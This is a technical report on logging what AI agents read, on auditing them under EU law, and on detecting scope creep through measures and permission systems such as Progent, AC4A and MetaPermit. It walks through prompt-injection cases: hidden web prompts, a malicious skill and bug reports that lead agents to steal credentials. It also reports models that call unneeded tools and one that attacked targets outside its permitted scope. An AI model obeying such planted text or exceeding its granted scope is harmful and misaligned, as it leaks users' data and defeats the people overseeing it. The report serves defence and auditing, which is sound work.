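In one staged attack, a coding agent had to download and build a software project. It followed the project's README to a web page with a hidden prompt, then read the machine's file of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model rated the trace as a likely attack. This shows that the method can connect a web page to a later theft of data. Zheng and colleagues report no harmless runs for comparison, so we can't tell how often the second model would raise a false alarm.

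The AgentSight paper reports an average overhead below 3% across three tasks: 3.4% for understanding a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling. These figures come from only three runs of each task with AgentSight and three without, and the model's response time may vary by more than the differences measured. The overhead is probably small, but the figures are too rough to justify setting a 3% limit for vendors.

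For the invoice agent, this method could show whether the warehouse receipt was in the request. Tracing each passage to its source is harder. AgentSight can match a local file to a passage in the prompt, but a search service on another machine returns the purchase order and the supplier's upload in one network response. The method also requires control of the machine, which rules out agents that a vendor hosts. Zheng and colleagues call these boundaries tamper-proof, but a person or agent with administrator rights on the machine could presumably remove the probes.

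### At a gateway or the provider

One gateway installation can cover many agents, whoever wrote them. It can record each request in full and block some of them. However, its records don't include memory writes or text that the harness cut, and they show which tool call produced a passage only if the message format includes that information. Some provider interfaces, such as OpenAI's Responses API, also let the harness send the identifier of an earlier response instead of repeating the conversation. The gateway then receives only the new part, and someone has to reconstruct the context from earlier requests.

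A gateway also misses every agent that doesn't use it. Levine and colleagues found agents and other applications at Datadog that sent requests straight to providers such as OpenAI. An inventory based on gateway traffic would have left them out. Levine and colleagues don't say how many there were, but Datadog sells monitoring software, so other companies should expect the same. A company can stop most agents and applications from bypassing the gateway by giving provider keys only to the gateway and blocking all other connections from its network to model providers.

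The gateway also adds another piece of software that an attacker can compromise. Levine and colleagues recount that in March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that many applications can use as a proxy to model providers. Such a proxy handles every prompt and often holds the provider keys.

The provider has the most exact copy of what reached the model, including any conversation stored on the provider's servers. Its log covers every agent that uses the company's account, but not agents that use another provider or an employee's personal account. The log also doesn't record what happened on the company's own machines, and the company gets only the fields the provider chooses to release.

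### A command that ran before the prompt

Levine and colleagues describe a malicious Claude Code add-on that shows how these capture points differ. Datadog's researchers found it in the wild and reproduced it in a controlled test. The add-on, a "skill" (a packaged set of instructions), used a feature that runs commands and pastes their output into the prompt, and it stole an access token before the model refused to run it. Someone reading a gateway or provider log of this session would see the refusal and conclude that the defence had worked.

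A harness log would include the theft only if the harness's developers had set it up to log prompt preparation. Operating-system probes would catch the new process and the outgoing connection. However, AgentSight's timing and text matching both start from a model response, and the model had not yet responded, so only the process tree would link the command to the agent.

Datadog's researchers also found that configuration files in a code project could make coding agents run the project's code before the developer had typed anything. If that code uses the developer's credentials, its actions will appear in other services' logs as the developer's.

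| Capture point | Records well | Misses | Who can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Source of each segment, compaction, memory, approvals | What scripts and other child processes do | Whoever can change the harness |
| Operating system | Requests in plain text, files, processes, connections | Hosted agents; authorship of remote text | Whoever administers the machine |
| Gateway | Requests and answers of every agent routed through it | Direct traffic; local actions; where passages came from | Any agent with its own key and an open route |
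| Model provider | The request as received, and any stored conversation | Local actions; where passages came from | Anyone with an account elsewhere |

### What the research has covered

Few researchers have combined these methods. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. Its conclusions on capture are based on the 16 studies that are mainly about how to produce logs.

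Most of the sixteen systems log from inside the agent's own software. A smaller group intercepts traffic at tools, gateways, protocols or the operating system. Wang and colleagues cite only two systems that combine inside and outside information, and they explain that each method needs the other. Outside capture records activity that the agent's own code misses, but someone then has to work out which agent and step it belongs to. Inside capture identifies the agent and step, but only while the framework exposes that information.

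Permissions are another gap in these logs, which commonly record inputs, outputs and timings but much more rarely the permission under which an action ran. Wang and colleagues count permission information as present only if the log records details such as granted rights, access scopes or authorization limits. An agent's name alone doesn't qualify. They trace the gap to how developers collect data. A wrapper can copy an argument automatically, but someone has to deliberately attach the permission to the action. This matters for scope creep because a log without permissions can show what the invoice agent opened but not what it was entitled to open at the time. Permission settings change, so looking them up months later may give the wrong answer.

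The survey covers research designs and largely leaves out product documentation, so it provides little evidence about what companies run. Sixteen studies are also a small base for general claims.

A company that controls its harness is probably best off writing the context log there and checking it against a copy from outside. If the harness logs a hash of each request it sends and the gateway computes the same hash on arrival, a request whose hash appears only at the gateway reveals a gap in the log. A company without a gateway can do a cruder check by comparing the input token count in its log with the count on the provider's bill. If the bill shows more tokens, some calls went unrecorded. Neither check would have caught the malicious skill. To catch that, the company would also need records from the operating system.

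### What products log by default

Most products don't record the text the model received unless an administrator asks for it. The entries for OpenAI's compliance interface and Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several companies, describe both as of 2025.

| Product | Default | Full prompts | Retrieved documents | Tool results | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry conventions | Model, operation, token counts, errors | Opt-in | Opt-in; may be only an ID and a relevance score | Opt-in | No field in the tool record |
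| Microsoft Purview for Copilot | User, time, place, resources accessed | Separate tools | References, not text | Not in the audit row | User's identity, not access rights |
| Amazon Bedrock invocation logs | Off | Yes, once on | If the harness put them in the prompt | If the harness put them in the prompt | Caller's identity only |
| Claude Code telemetry | Off; once on, sizes, costs, tool events | Opt-in | Opt-in | Opt-in; partial unless full requests are on | Accept or reject, and the kind of source |
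| OpenAI compliance interface (ChatGPT Enterprise) | Company has to connect it | Yes | Uploaded files; ask about search results | Ask OpenAI | Ask OpenAI |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines names for the fields that monitoring products exchange. Chat history, system instructions, the tool definitions given to the model, tool arguments, tool results and retrieved documents are opt-in, and logging software should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default. Even when retrieved documents are recorded, the conventions specify only an identifier and a relevance score. That record would show that the supplier's upload was in run B's search results, but if the supplier later replaced the file, an auditor who followed the identifier would find the new version.

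These conventions still have "development" status, and OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now points to a separate repository. A product that supports them may therefore implement an older version. Support for OpenTelemetry doesn't mean that a product keeps prompts, whichever version it implements.

#### Microsoft Copilot

If a company has auditing switched on, Microsoft automatically records Copilot use in Purview, its compliance service. Each record identifies the user and when and where Copilot was used, and refers to the files, sites and other resources that Copilot accessed to produce its answer. The record shows what Copilot reached, but not which passages the model read.

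The audit log row doesn't include the conversation's text, according to CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026). Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* calls this a deliberate choice for privacy and security, and uses eDiscovery, Purview's tool for legal searches, to get the prompts. For agents that companies build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft puts only the conversation's identifier in the audit log. A separate product, Data Security Posture Management for AI, "attempts to retrieve" the chat text. Investigators who need the text should test that retrieval before an incident.

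The list of accessed files can also omit files the agent read. In 2025 a security researcher reported that Copilot could sometimes summarise a file without leaving a reference to it in the audit log, and Microsoft fixed the fault. A customer could not have noticed this from the log, which looked the same as if Copilot had never opened the file. A company can test for such faults by regularly asking Copilot about a known test file and checking that the reference appears.

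An undated Microsoft page lists further gaps. Auditing doesn't cover Copilot in Teams when transcripts are off, and the records don't identify the device. The page also lists administrative changes as unaudited, but Microsoft's main documentation now lists them as audited, so part of the page's list is probably out of date.

#### Claude Code

Anthropic's *Monitoring* guide describes what Claude Code records when telemetry is on. The default events include the length of each prompt, the size of each tool's input and result, token counts, costs, and whether the tool call was allowed. Separate settings add the text of prompts, tool arguments and tool content.

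Even with the switch for tool content on, Claude Code doesn't record the output of calls that ended in an error, or any images and PDFs the agent read. If an agent read a supplier's PDF invoice, that part of the log would contain none of its text.

Another Claude Code switch exports each full request to the model. This option is the closest to the simple context log of request copies, and it shares that log's weaknesses. By default, Claude Code cuts each exported request at 60 KB, or about 15,000 tokens at four characters each. A session that starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with each call would pass that limit at the fourth call. If the cut removes the end of the request, some of the newest messages may be missing from that call onward. Claude Code can instead write uncut copies to files and put a pointer in the log, but then the company has to collect and protect those files.

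Claude Code does better than most on permissions because it logs each decision to allow or reject a tool. The log distinguishes a person's one-time approval from a lasting one and from an automatic decision. But the label for automatic decisions, "config", covers company policy, the user's own rules, the current permission mode and tools that count as inherently safe, so an auditor can tell that nobody was asked at that moment but not which of these applied.

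Administrators should also set the export settings centrally. Otherwise, material the agent works on could disable the log meant to monitor it. Claude Code ignores a code repository's attempts to turn telemetry on or redirect it, but a repository's settings file can still turn an export off unless the managed settings, or the way the company starts Claude Code, already set that value.

### Storing each segment once

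Companies worry about the size of a full-text log, and copying every request does waste a great deal of space. Take an illustrative run of 40 calls. The first request has 10,000 tokens, and each later request adds 2,000 tokens of new material to everything before it:

- Tokens sent: 40 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 400,000 + 1,560,000 = 1,960,000
- Distinct tokens: 10,000 + 39 × 2,000 = 88,000

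The harness sends about 22 times as much text as it has. It can avoid storing the repeats by using each segment's content hash as its address in the store:

1. Before each call, the harness hashes every segment in the request.
2. It looks up each hash in the store, and saves the text only if the hash is new.
3. For the call itself, it saves an ordered list of hashes.

To rebuild a request, an auditor reads its list of hashes and fetches each text in turn. If the first request has five segments and each later one adds another, the run's 40 lists hold 980 hashes of 64 characters, or 63 KB. At four bytes a token, storing the run's text once takes 352 KB, compared with 7.8 MB for full copies. Including the lists, the saving is about 19-fold. At 1,000 runs a day, six months of logs would take roughly 76 GB instead of 1.4 TB. Longer runs save more, because the total size of full copies grows with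 the square of the number of calls. At 100 calls, the saving would be about 52-fold, not counting the lists.

The harness can lose most of this saving if it writes the current time into the system prompt and treats the opening 10,000 tokens as one segment, because that segment then has a new hash at every call. The store keeps 478,000 tokens instead of 88,000, and the saving falls to about fourfold. Making the timestamp its own segment fixes this.

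In Datadog's customer traces, system prompts made up 69% of all input tokens, according to Levine and colleagues. Storing each version of a system prompt once would remove about two thirds of the volume, even if nothing else repeated. But average tokens per request more than doubled in a year for the median customer and quadrupled for customers at the 90th percentile.

OpenTelemetry recommends a similar split for production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern. The text goes into external storage with its own access controls, and the trace holds only references to it. Logging software can offer a hook that uploads the text. Many monitoring systems keep only a sample of their traces to save money, but the hook should still run for every call, because the sample may not include a run that turns out to be fraudulent. OpenTelemetry hasn't yet defined a standard format for the references,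 so a company that changes vendors may have to convert them.

### The case against keeping the text

Even when storage is cheap, a company may decide not to keep the text. Besides cost, OpenTelemetry lists regulation and the need for different access rules as reasons to leave content out.

A full-text log would help a reviewer discover that the invoice agent read the overtime sheet without needing it, but the log would also hold a second copy of the pay data in a system that engineers can search. Levine and colleagues found email addresses and other personal data in both the prompts and the answers of Datadog's own agents. Tool results can also bring passwords and access tokens into the context.

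The usual response is redaction, in which the harness masks sensitive values before it writes the text to the log. Passwords and tokens are the easy case because an auditor almost never needs their actual values. Levine and colleagues note that an agent may legitimately pass a credential to an authorized tool, so the harness has to mask the credential in the log but not in the call itself.

Masking other values can remove evidence. For example, a common invoice fraud changes the supplier's bank account number, and a log that masks account numbers would hide the change. If the harness instead replaces each account number with a keyed hash, an auditor can see that the account on the invoice differs from the one in the supplier register without learning either number. The harness has to strip spaces and other formatting first, or the same number formatted two ways will give two hashes. Anyone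 who holds the key can test guesses at an account number, so the people who search the log shouldn't have it.

Redaction also changes the content hash, so the hash of a masked email won't match the hash of the email the model received. The record needs both hashes and a note of what the harness masked. Automatic redaction reduces the risk of exposing personal data but will miss some, particularly in free text, so access should still be restricted.

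Employees also object that a manager could use the record to judge how hard people work or who is looking for another job. Few people type anything to an invoice agent, but a log of Copilot prompts contains staff members' drafts, doubts and questions about their own sick leave. Deleting names doesn't help much when the text itself identifies the writer. Access rules therefore have to let analysts search the records of sources and hashes but open the text only for a named incident, with a second person's approval and a log entry recording the access. Purview already has part of this separation, since its audit rows omit the wording of prompts and responses, which can be seen only with the right permissions and policies.

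A store with the text of every email and contract that the agents read is also worth stealing. Encryption and separate access make theft harder, but only deletion limits how much a successful thief can take. After deletion, however, the company can use the remaining hash only to check whether a copy that somebody produces matches the original. If the supplier in run B has removed its "delivery confirmation", the company can still show that the model received a document from the supplier and did not receive a warehouse receipt, but it can't show what the document claimed.

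The company can keep text longer for runs with greater consequences. For example, it might keep the text of ordinary runs for 30 days, the text behind approved payments until the annual audit, and the records without text for longer than either. This works only if the text is stored outside the hash chain that protects the records, because otherwise every deletion would look like tampering. Since many runs may share one stored copy of a segment, the harness also has to check that no other run still needs the segment before deleting it.

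On balance, the invoice agent's owner should keep the text, at least for a while. Without it, a reviewer could tell which sources the model had but could not check a summary against its original or read a planted instruction. The argument is weaker for a general assistant like Copilot, which reads far more personal material and often takes no action with serious consequences. For that kind of assistant, a record of sources may be enough until an incident justifies keeping more.

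### Logging and retention law

The EU's AI Act sets logging requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed uses such as recruitment, law enforcement and credit scoring of individuals. An agent that screens job applicants would usually count as high-risk, but one that only matches invoices almost certainly would not.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risky situations and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring after it goes on sale and while it is in use. The article doesn't require full prompts, and it sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input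 data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, a tool-call log might be enough under a narrow reading. But if the main risk is that an agent relies on false text, a log that omits the agent's sources seems unlikely to help anyone identify that risk.

Article 19 covers log retention by the system's provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use it. Both must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise. The vendor of a hosted agent may hold most of the record, so a deployer should settle in the contract which logs it will receive and for how long. Article 26 also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a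 high-risk system at work.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies, and it lets a company collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and keep that data only as long as the purpose requires. It still covers data in which names are masked with a keyed hash if the company can link the hashes to people. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies to logs, but Article 12 leaves room to decide what those logs contain. A company can therefore keep its records of events and sources for six months or more and delete most of the text much sooner, as long as the remaining log still serves the purposes of Article 12.

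ISO/IEC 24970, a technical standard on logging for AI systems, may eventually settle some of these choices. It became a draft international standard in 2025, and its wording can change before publication, so a vendor that claims to conform should say to which version. Even after publication, conforming to a standard gives a company a legal presumption of meeting the AI Act's requirements only once the European Commission has listed that standard in the EU's Official Journal.

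## Detecting scope creep

To find scope creep in a context log, a company needs a statement of what the task requires. It has to compare the log with that statement regularly, because one week's figures can't show growth. Most of this work is routine, but deciding what the task requires is hard, and every method for doing so fails in some cases.

### The procedure

The comparison works with data classes, which are kinds of business data such as purchase orders or payroll.

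1. The task's owner writes down which data classes the task needs. The invoice agent needs four: supplier invoices, purchase orders, warehouse receipts, and the supplier register, which holds each supplier's bank details. The declaration can include conditions, such as "contracts, but only when a supplier disputes a price".
2. The harness labels each segment with its source and data class as the segment enters the context.
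3. After each run, a script lists the classes that the agent read but the owner had not declared.
4. The company plots the excess week by week.
5. For each undeclared class, the owner either revokes the agent's access or amends the declaration and gives a reason.

The record format described earlier has a sensitivity label for each segment, but the label "commercial" covers both a purchase order and a rival supplier's price list. Step 2 therefore needs a finer class. The harness can usually take this class from the folder or database table that held the data. The class will be wrong if someone has misfiled a document, so a person should check a sample. Segments of unknown class should count as undeclared. Otherwise, data from a folder that nobody has classified would never appear in the figures.

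Summaries and memories take on the classes of the segments they came from, so classifying them requires a record of those sources, or lineage. A record with many gaps may not be enough. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of shared memory for data analysis in which blocking the measured leaks required recording 75–90% of the lineage.

If the owner approves every new class, the declaration grows along with what the agent reads, and the excess stays at zero despite the scope creep. The company should therefore also plot the number of declared classes and have a second person approve additions.

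### Two measures

The first measure describes permissions:

*unused grant share = granted classes the agent never read ÷ all granted classes*

The second describes reading:

*outside share = data tokens from undeclared classes ÷ all data tokens*

Data tokens are the tokens in documents, messages, tool results and memories. They exclude system prompts, tool descriptions and instruction files, because counting those would make excess reading look smaller. System prompts made up 69% of input tokens in Datadog's traces. At that level, if 18% of data tokens came from outside the task's scope, they would be less than 6% of all input tokens.

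Each segment counts once per run, when it first enters the context. If it counted again at every later call, a payroll sheet the agent found in its second step would weigh far more than the same sheet found in its last step. Memories from earlier sessions count, but summaries written during the run don't, because their sources have already been counted.

Calculating the unused grant share requires a record of what the agent was allowed to open in that period, which many logs lack. The share is also a bad target, because it falls when the agent starts reading things it shouldn't.

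### The invoice agent over eight weeks

Suppose the company measures its invoice agent in its first week and again in its eighth (all figures are illustrative).

| | Week 1 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the search endpoint per day | 200 | 200 |
| Data classes granted | 40 | 40 |
| Data classes needed | 4 | 4 |
| Data classes read | 5 | 11 |
| Unused grant share | 35 of 40 (87.5%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
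| Data tokens read | 3,000,000 | 3,600,000 |
| Data tokens outside the declared need | 60,000 | 648,000 |
| Outside share | 2% | 18% |

In both weeks, the tool-call log shows 200 calls a day to one search endpoint, each with an order number as the query. The unused share of the grant fell by 15 points, which looks like an improvement. Only the two rows on reading outside the need show the problem. The agent read about 2.95 million tokens of needed data in each week, so nearly all the growth in its reading came from data it didn't need.

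If the agent read no other classes in the weeks between, it has never read 29 of its 40 classes, and none of the 29 is in the declaration. The company can revoke all 29, but it should first ask the owner whether any quarterly or annual task needs them. Restoring a grant is quick if the owner overlooks one.

The other seven undeclared classes need a closer look, because the agent did read them and somebody has to find out why.

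| Data class | Tokens in week 8 | How it reached the context | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier contracts | 210,000 | The search tool now returns ten passages instead of four | Allow for disputed prices only |
| Overtime sheets | 150,000 | Warehouse staff save them next to the receipts | Revoke, and move the sheets |
| Expense claims | 90,000 | The IT department added the expenses drive to the search index | Revoke |
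| Rival price lists | 70,000 | They list the same part numbers as the orders | Revoke |
| Budget forecasts | 68,000 | The longer search results | Revoke |
| Bank statements | 40,000 | The agent looked for earlier payments of the same invoice | Replace with a lookup that returns only "paid" or "not paid" |
| Legal letters | 20,000 | A lawyer saved them in a supplier's folder | Revoke, and tell the lawyer |

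An investigator should start with the overtime sheets and the legal letters, even though the contracts account for more tokens. The outside share gives equal weight to payroll tokens and price-list tokens, so the company also needs to rank the classes by harm. Counting the runs with any outside reading also helps, because one run that opens an enormous file can raise the share for the whole week.

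Revoking a permission doesn't always end access. If the search tool runs under its own account, it will keep returning overtime sheets regardless of the agent's permissions. Two permissions can also cover the same data. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), which presents a permission system for agents, gives the example of read access to a whole year of a calendar and separate access to October. Revoking either one leaves October open. After each revocation, someone should run a search through the agent's own tools to confirm that the data no longer comes back.

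### Deciding what a task needs

*SkillScope* (2026), a study of add-on skills for agents, points out that the same action can be proper in one task and excessive in another. A single list of permissions for the whole agent will therefore be too broad for most of its tasks. A company can determine what a task needs in four ways.

#### The owner's declaration

An owner can say what the task requires. Owners tend to add extra classes to be safe, because a missing class stops work at once while an extra one causes no visible trouble. They also forget rare cases, such as a credit note that arrives twice a year.

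People can agree on what a request needs when the rules are strict. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 requests in eight areas such as banking, healthcare and travel, with six tools available in each area. Two trained annotators independently marked the smallest set of tools that each request's literal words required. They disagreed on 22 requests, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Their task was easier than an owner's because they had only six tools to consider and were told to read every request literally. An owner faces forty data classes and colleagues who expect the agent to use common sense.

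#### A baseline of past runs

A company can instead assume that the agent needs whatever it usually reads, and investigate departures from that baseline. This takes little effort and catches sudden changes, but it treats any unnecessary reading in the first weeks as normal. The invoice agent already read rival price lists in week 1, so its baseline would include them. This method would also flag a legitimate year-end task that the agent had not done before.

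Slow creep is the hardest kind to detect. In the example, the outside share rises by 16 points over seven weeks, or about 2.3 points a week if the rise is steady. An alarm set to go off when the share is five points above the previous week's would miss this entirely. The same alarm would go off in week 4 if it compared each week with week 1. The baseline should therefore stay fixed until a person approves a new one. An alert on the first appearance of any undeclared class would be faster still, because it doesn't depend on the volume growing.

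#### Inference from the user's request

A model can read the request and work out which data it calls for. This suits one-off requests that no owner has described in advance. The model errs most when the request is vague, such as "process today's invoices", which doesn't name any data class.

An agent's need for access can also emerge during the run. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The agent finds out only after reading the email that it must summarise recent messages and post the summary to Slack. Permissions inferred from the request alone would be too narrow. But if the system also infers permissions from what the agent reads, anyone who can write to the agent can widen them. In this example, one of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker.

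#### Replay with a source removed

The harness can rerun a recorded task with one source removed and the payment tool replaced by a dummy, then check whether the outcome changes. Each test needs several runs because a model's answers vary.

Replay measures whether a document influenced a decision, which can differ from whether the agent needed it. In run B the agent approved the payment without a warehouse receipt. A replay of run A without its receipt might well end in approval too, and the company would wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't need receipts. The receipt is a safeguard, so it changes the outcome only in the rare case when something is wrong. Replay also underestimates the importance of duplicated information, since removing just one of two documents with the same information doesn't change the decision. It can also make an improper source look necessary. If the agent approves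 because of the supplier's own upload, removing the upload changes the decision, even though the agent should never have relied on it.

For a repetitive task such as invoice matching, the owner's declaration should be the standard, because only the owner can say which checks the agent must make. A fixed baseline helps find new classes, and replay is useful for questioning a doubtful entry, provided the entry isn't a safeguard. These judgments about baselines and replay are based on how the methods work, not on a measured comparison.

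### Why agents read more than they need

An agent's access is often too wide from the start because the agent inherited it from a person. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that runs with all of its developer's access to files, commands and the network. The agent reads a bug report with a hidden instruction to send the developer's cloud credentials to an outside server and delete the project's history. The developer's access permits every step. The invoice agent probably got its forty classes the same way, from the finance manager who set it up. Giving the agent its own account, which starts with no access, avoids this.

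Broad search tools are another cause. *AgentRaft* (2026), a study of data over-exposure, explains that designers let tools return broad data so that one tool can serve many tasks, without considering what each task strictly needs. Such tools account for most of the growth in the invoice example. Developers can fix this by changing the tool to return fewer passages, filter by data class, or look up one field instead of returning a document.

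Permissions also last beyond the task they were granted for. In AC4A, they remain until someone removes them. Sharma and Grossman note that a user might let an agent change one calendar event, and that the agent could later use the same permission to delete a different event on that day. Permissions that expire after one use would prevent this, but somebody would have to decide when each should expire. In a review of 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, Chen and colleagues found that work on revoking permissions was weak compared with work on attacks.

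Giving models more tools also increases excess calls, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues kept the requests the same and varied the number of available tools from 4 to 48. Excess calls increased as the number of tools rose to 24, at which point the models made 1.97 times as many calls as needed. With 36 tools, they made 2.00 times as many.

#### Models that exceed the request

Even with sensible permissions and tools, models tend to fetch more than the request requires. Zhang and colleagues gave seven recent models 240 requests, each worded three ways, from precise to vague. The ratio of tools called to tools needed ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3 also missed more of the needed tools than any other model, so its low ratio doesn't show that it avoids unnecessary calls.

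The wording of the request had the largest effect on excess calls. Precise requests produced almost none, while vague requests for the same data led to 2.7 times as many calls as necessary. In half of the excess calls, the agent explored data closely related to the request, such as transaction history when the user had asked for a balance. In another fifth, it anticipated a follow-up question. Changing the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, made no measurable difference.

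Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern as a matter of lopsided costs. Suppose a tool has probability *θ* of being needed. Calling it when it isn't needed costs *c⁺*, and leaving it out when it is needed costs *c⁻*. The expected cost of calling is (1 − *θ*)*c⁺*, and the expected cost of not calling is *θc⁻*. Calling is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

*θ* > *c⁺* / (*c⁺* + *c⁻*)

If a model behaves as though skipping a needed tool call were nine times as bad as making an unnecessary one, it will call every tool with more than a 10% chance of being needed. When a request is vague, many tools exceed that threshold. Zhang and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and don't claim to have found the mechanism inside the models.

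The OverAct ratio counts calls, not text, so it would miss the creep in the invoice example. The agent needs one search per invoice and makes one, so the ratio is 1.0 in both week 1 and week 8.

*FORTIS* (2026) also found that agents chose over-privileged skills in ordinary use, with no attacker, across model families and subject areas. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that most sometimes chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have been enough. They did so more often after a tool had failed. A company could therefore check whether its agent reads outside its task more often in runs with errors. If it does, repairing an unreliable search tool might reduce that reading more than a new rule would.

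Stronger models still show scope creep. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model sometimes went ahead without asking for permission, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its permitted scope, in simulations with its cyber safeguards switched off. Writing limits only into the prompt is therefore not enough, and compaction can also drop them.

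### Systems that set permissions for each task

Several research systems set limits for each task and enforce them outside the model. They also produce records that help detect scope creep.

#### Progent

Shi and colleagues' Progent keeps a list of rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request. For the request about Alice's email, they allow only a search for that email.
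2. Progent checks each tool call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. This check uses no model.
3. After each tool result, the language model may propose new rules.
4. A solver, a program that can prove whether one set of conditions covers another, tests whether the new rules would allow more than the old ones.
5. Progent applies narrower rules at once. Wider ones take effect only with approval, which can come from a person or an automatic setting.

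The sequence of rules records, with dates, what the task seemed to need at each step, and the approvals show when it seemed to need more. A company that saves both can see which tasks regularly need more than their first rules allowed.

Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many of their assigned tasks as they did without Progent. In these tests, Progent automatically approved every request for wider rules, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions that would need such a review.

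*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because hand-written rules are prone to error and text planted in a tool result may lead the update step to loosen the limits. The approval step addresses the second problem as long as the approver refuses some requests.

We can learn little about excess reading from the AgentDojo result, because Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools throughout that test and the agent could read as widely as those tools permitted. Progent also checks a call's arguments but not its results. Its rules could allow a search for PO-1180 and would not block the overtime sheet if the search returned it.

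#### AC4A

Sharma and Grossman's AC4A attaches permissions to data instead of tools. An application arranges its data in a hierarchy, such as year, month and day for a calendar, and each permission combines a place in the hierarchy with an action such as "read". For each call, the application works out which permissions are sufficient. AC4A subtracts the ones the agent has and allows the call only if nothing remains.

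If an agent has permission to read data for June but requests data for July, AC4A refuses the request and reports that permission for July is missing. It logs every time a permission is created, used or removed, and which permission allowed or blocked each access. A company could use such a log to find permissions that were granted but never used.

AC4A's log is only as accurate as the application's description of its own calls. If the application describes a calendar function as reading January, but the function also returns half of February, AC4A will record only January. Comparing its log with the context log would expose the error, because the February entries would appear among the segments the model received.

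For agents that use a web browser, AC4A hides forbidden parts of a page before the agent sees the page, which directly limits what enters the context. But elements that nobody has mapped stay visible, and a site redesign can break the mapping.

AC4A doesn't decide which permissions a task needs, a problem Sharma and Grossman call an open question. One of its settings lets a language model grant any missing permission and retry, which they say provides no security beyond logging. They demonstrate the system on a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking but give no success rates. The demonstrations are evidence that AC4A can work, but they don't show how often it interferes with an agent's task.

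#### MetaPermit

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, divide the decision between a model and a fixed set of rules. Before each tool call, a language model answers five multiple-choice questions:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the goal clear?
- Could the action do irreversible harm or disclose private data?
- Does the tool serve the goal directly, as a prerequisite, as support, or not at all?
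- Does the user's request justify the call's arguments?

The rules then turn the answers into a decision. For example, one rule blocks any call with arguments that the request doesn't justify. The five answers and the rule that applied form a record of each decision, which an auditor can read without interpreting free text.

The fourth answer is the most useful for detecting scope creep. If the share of calls marked "support" rises from month to month, the agent is probably drifting away from its core task. Measuring that trend would require many calls, because the answers are unstable. Ma and colleagues ran 50 decisions through the system 20 times each with identical inputs. All five answers stayed the same in every repeat for only 6% of the decisions. The final verdict stayed the same for 42%, compared with 32% when the model gave the verdict directly. On average, 90% of the repeats agreed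 with the most common verdict, so most of the variation came from occasional runs with a different verdict. Even so, the system might allow a call once and refuse the same call later.

MetaPermit let no malicious call through when Ma and colleagues tested it on 7,545 attack cases with each of two open-weight models. They also submitted 95 malicious calls directly, together with a planted text that revealed the rules and asked for favourable answers. The text changed the answer about risk in 16.8% of cases, but MetaPermit still blocked all 95 calls.

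Progent, MetaPermit and AC4A's API version all decide before a tool runs, based on the call, so none of them would have detected that the invoice agent's search tool was returning more passages. To control that, the harness has to check the labels on the results, which step 2 of the procedure provides, and withhold undeclared classes before they enter the context.

### Whether narrow scopes break useful work

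People who run agents object that tight permissions stop the agents from doing their job. An agent is useful partly because it finds things nobody told it to look for, and a clerk who has to approve every extra document it reads may save no time over matching the invoices himself.

The evidence on task success supports the objection for some kinds of work. These are Ma and colleagues' results for tasks completed while an attack was under way:

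| Tasks | MiniMax-M2.7, no defence | MiniMax-M2.7, MetaPermit | Qwen3-235B, no defence | Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven sets | 62.8% | 53.9% | 62.4% | 50.1% |
| Office work (AgentDojo) | 82.6% | 82.1% | 65.2% | 77.1% |
| Banking (AgentDojo) | 74.2% | 66.5% | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| Shopping (AgentDyn) | 31.4% | 16.7% | 45.1% | 9.3% |
| Daily life (AgentDyn) | 54.8% | 35.6% | 61.0% | 14.8% |
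| GitHub (AgentDyn) | 54.5% | 29.7% | 69.1% | 19.2% |

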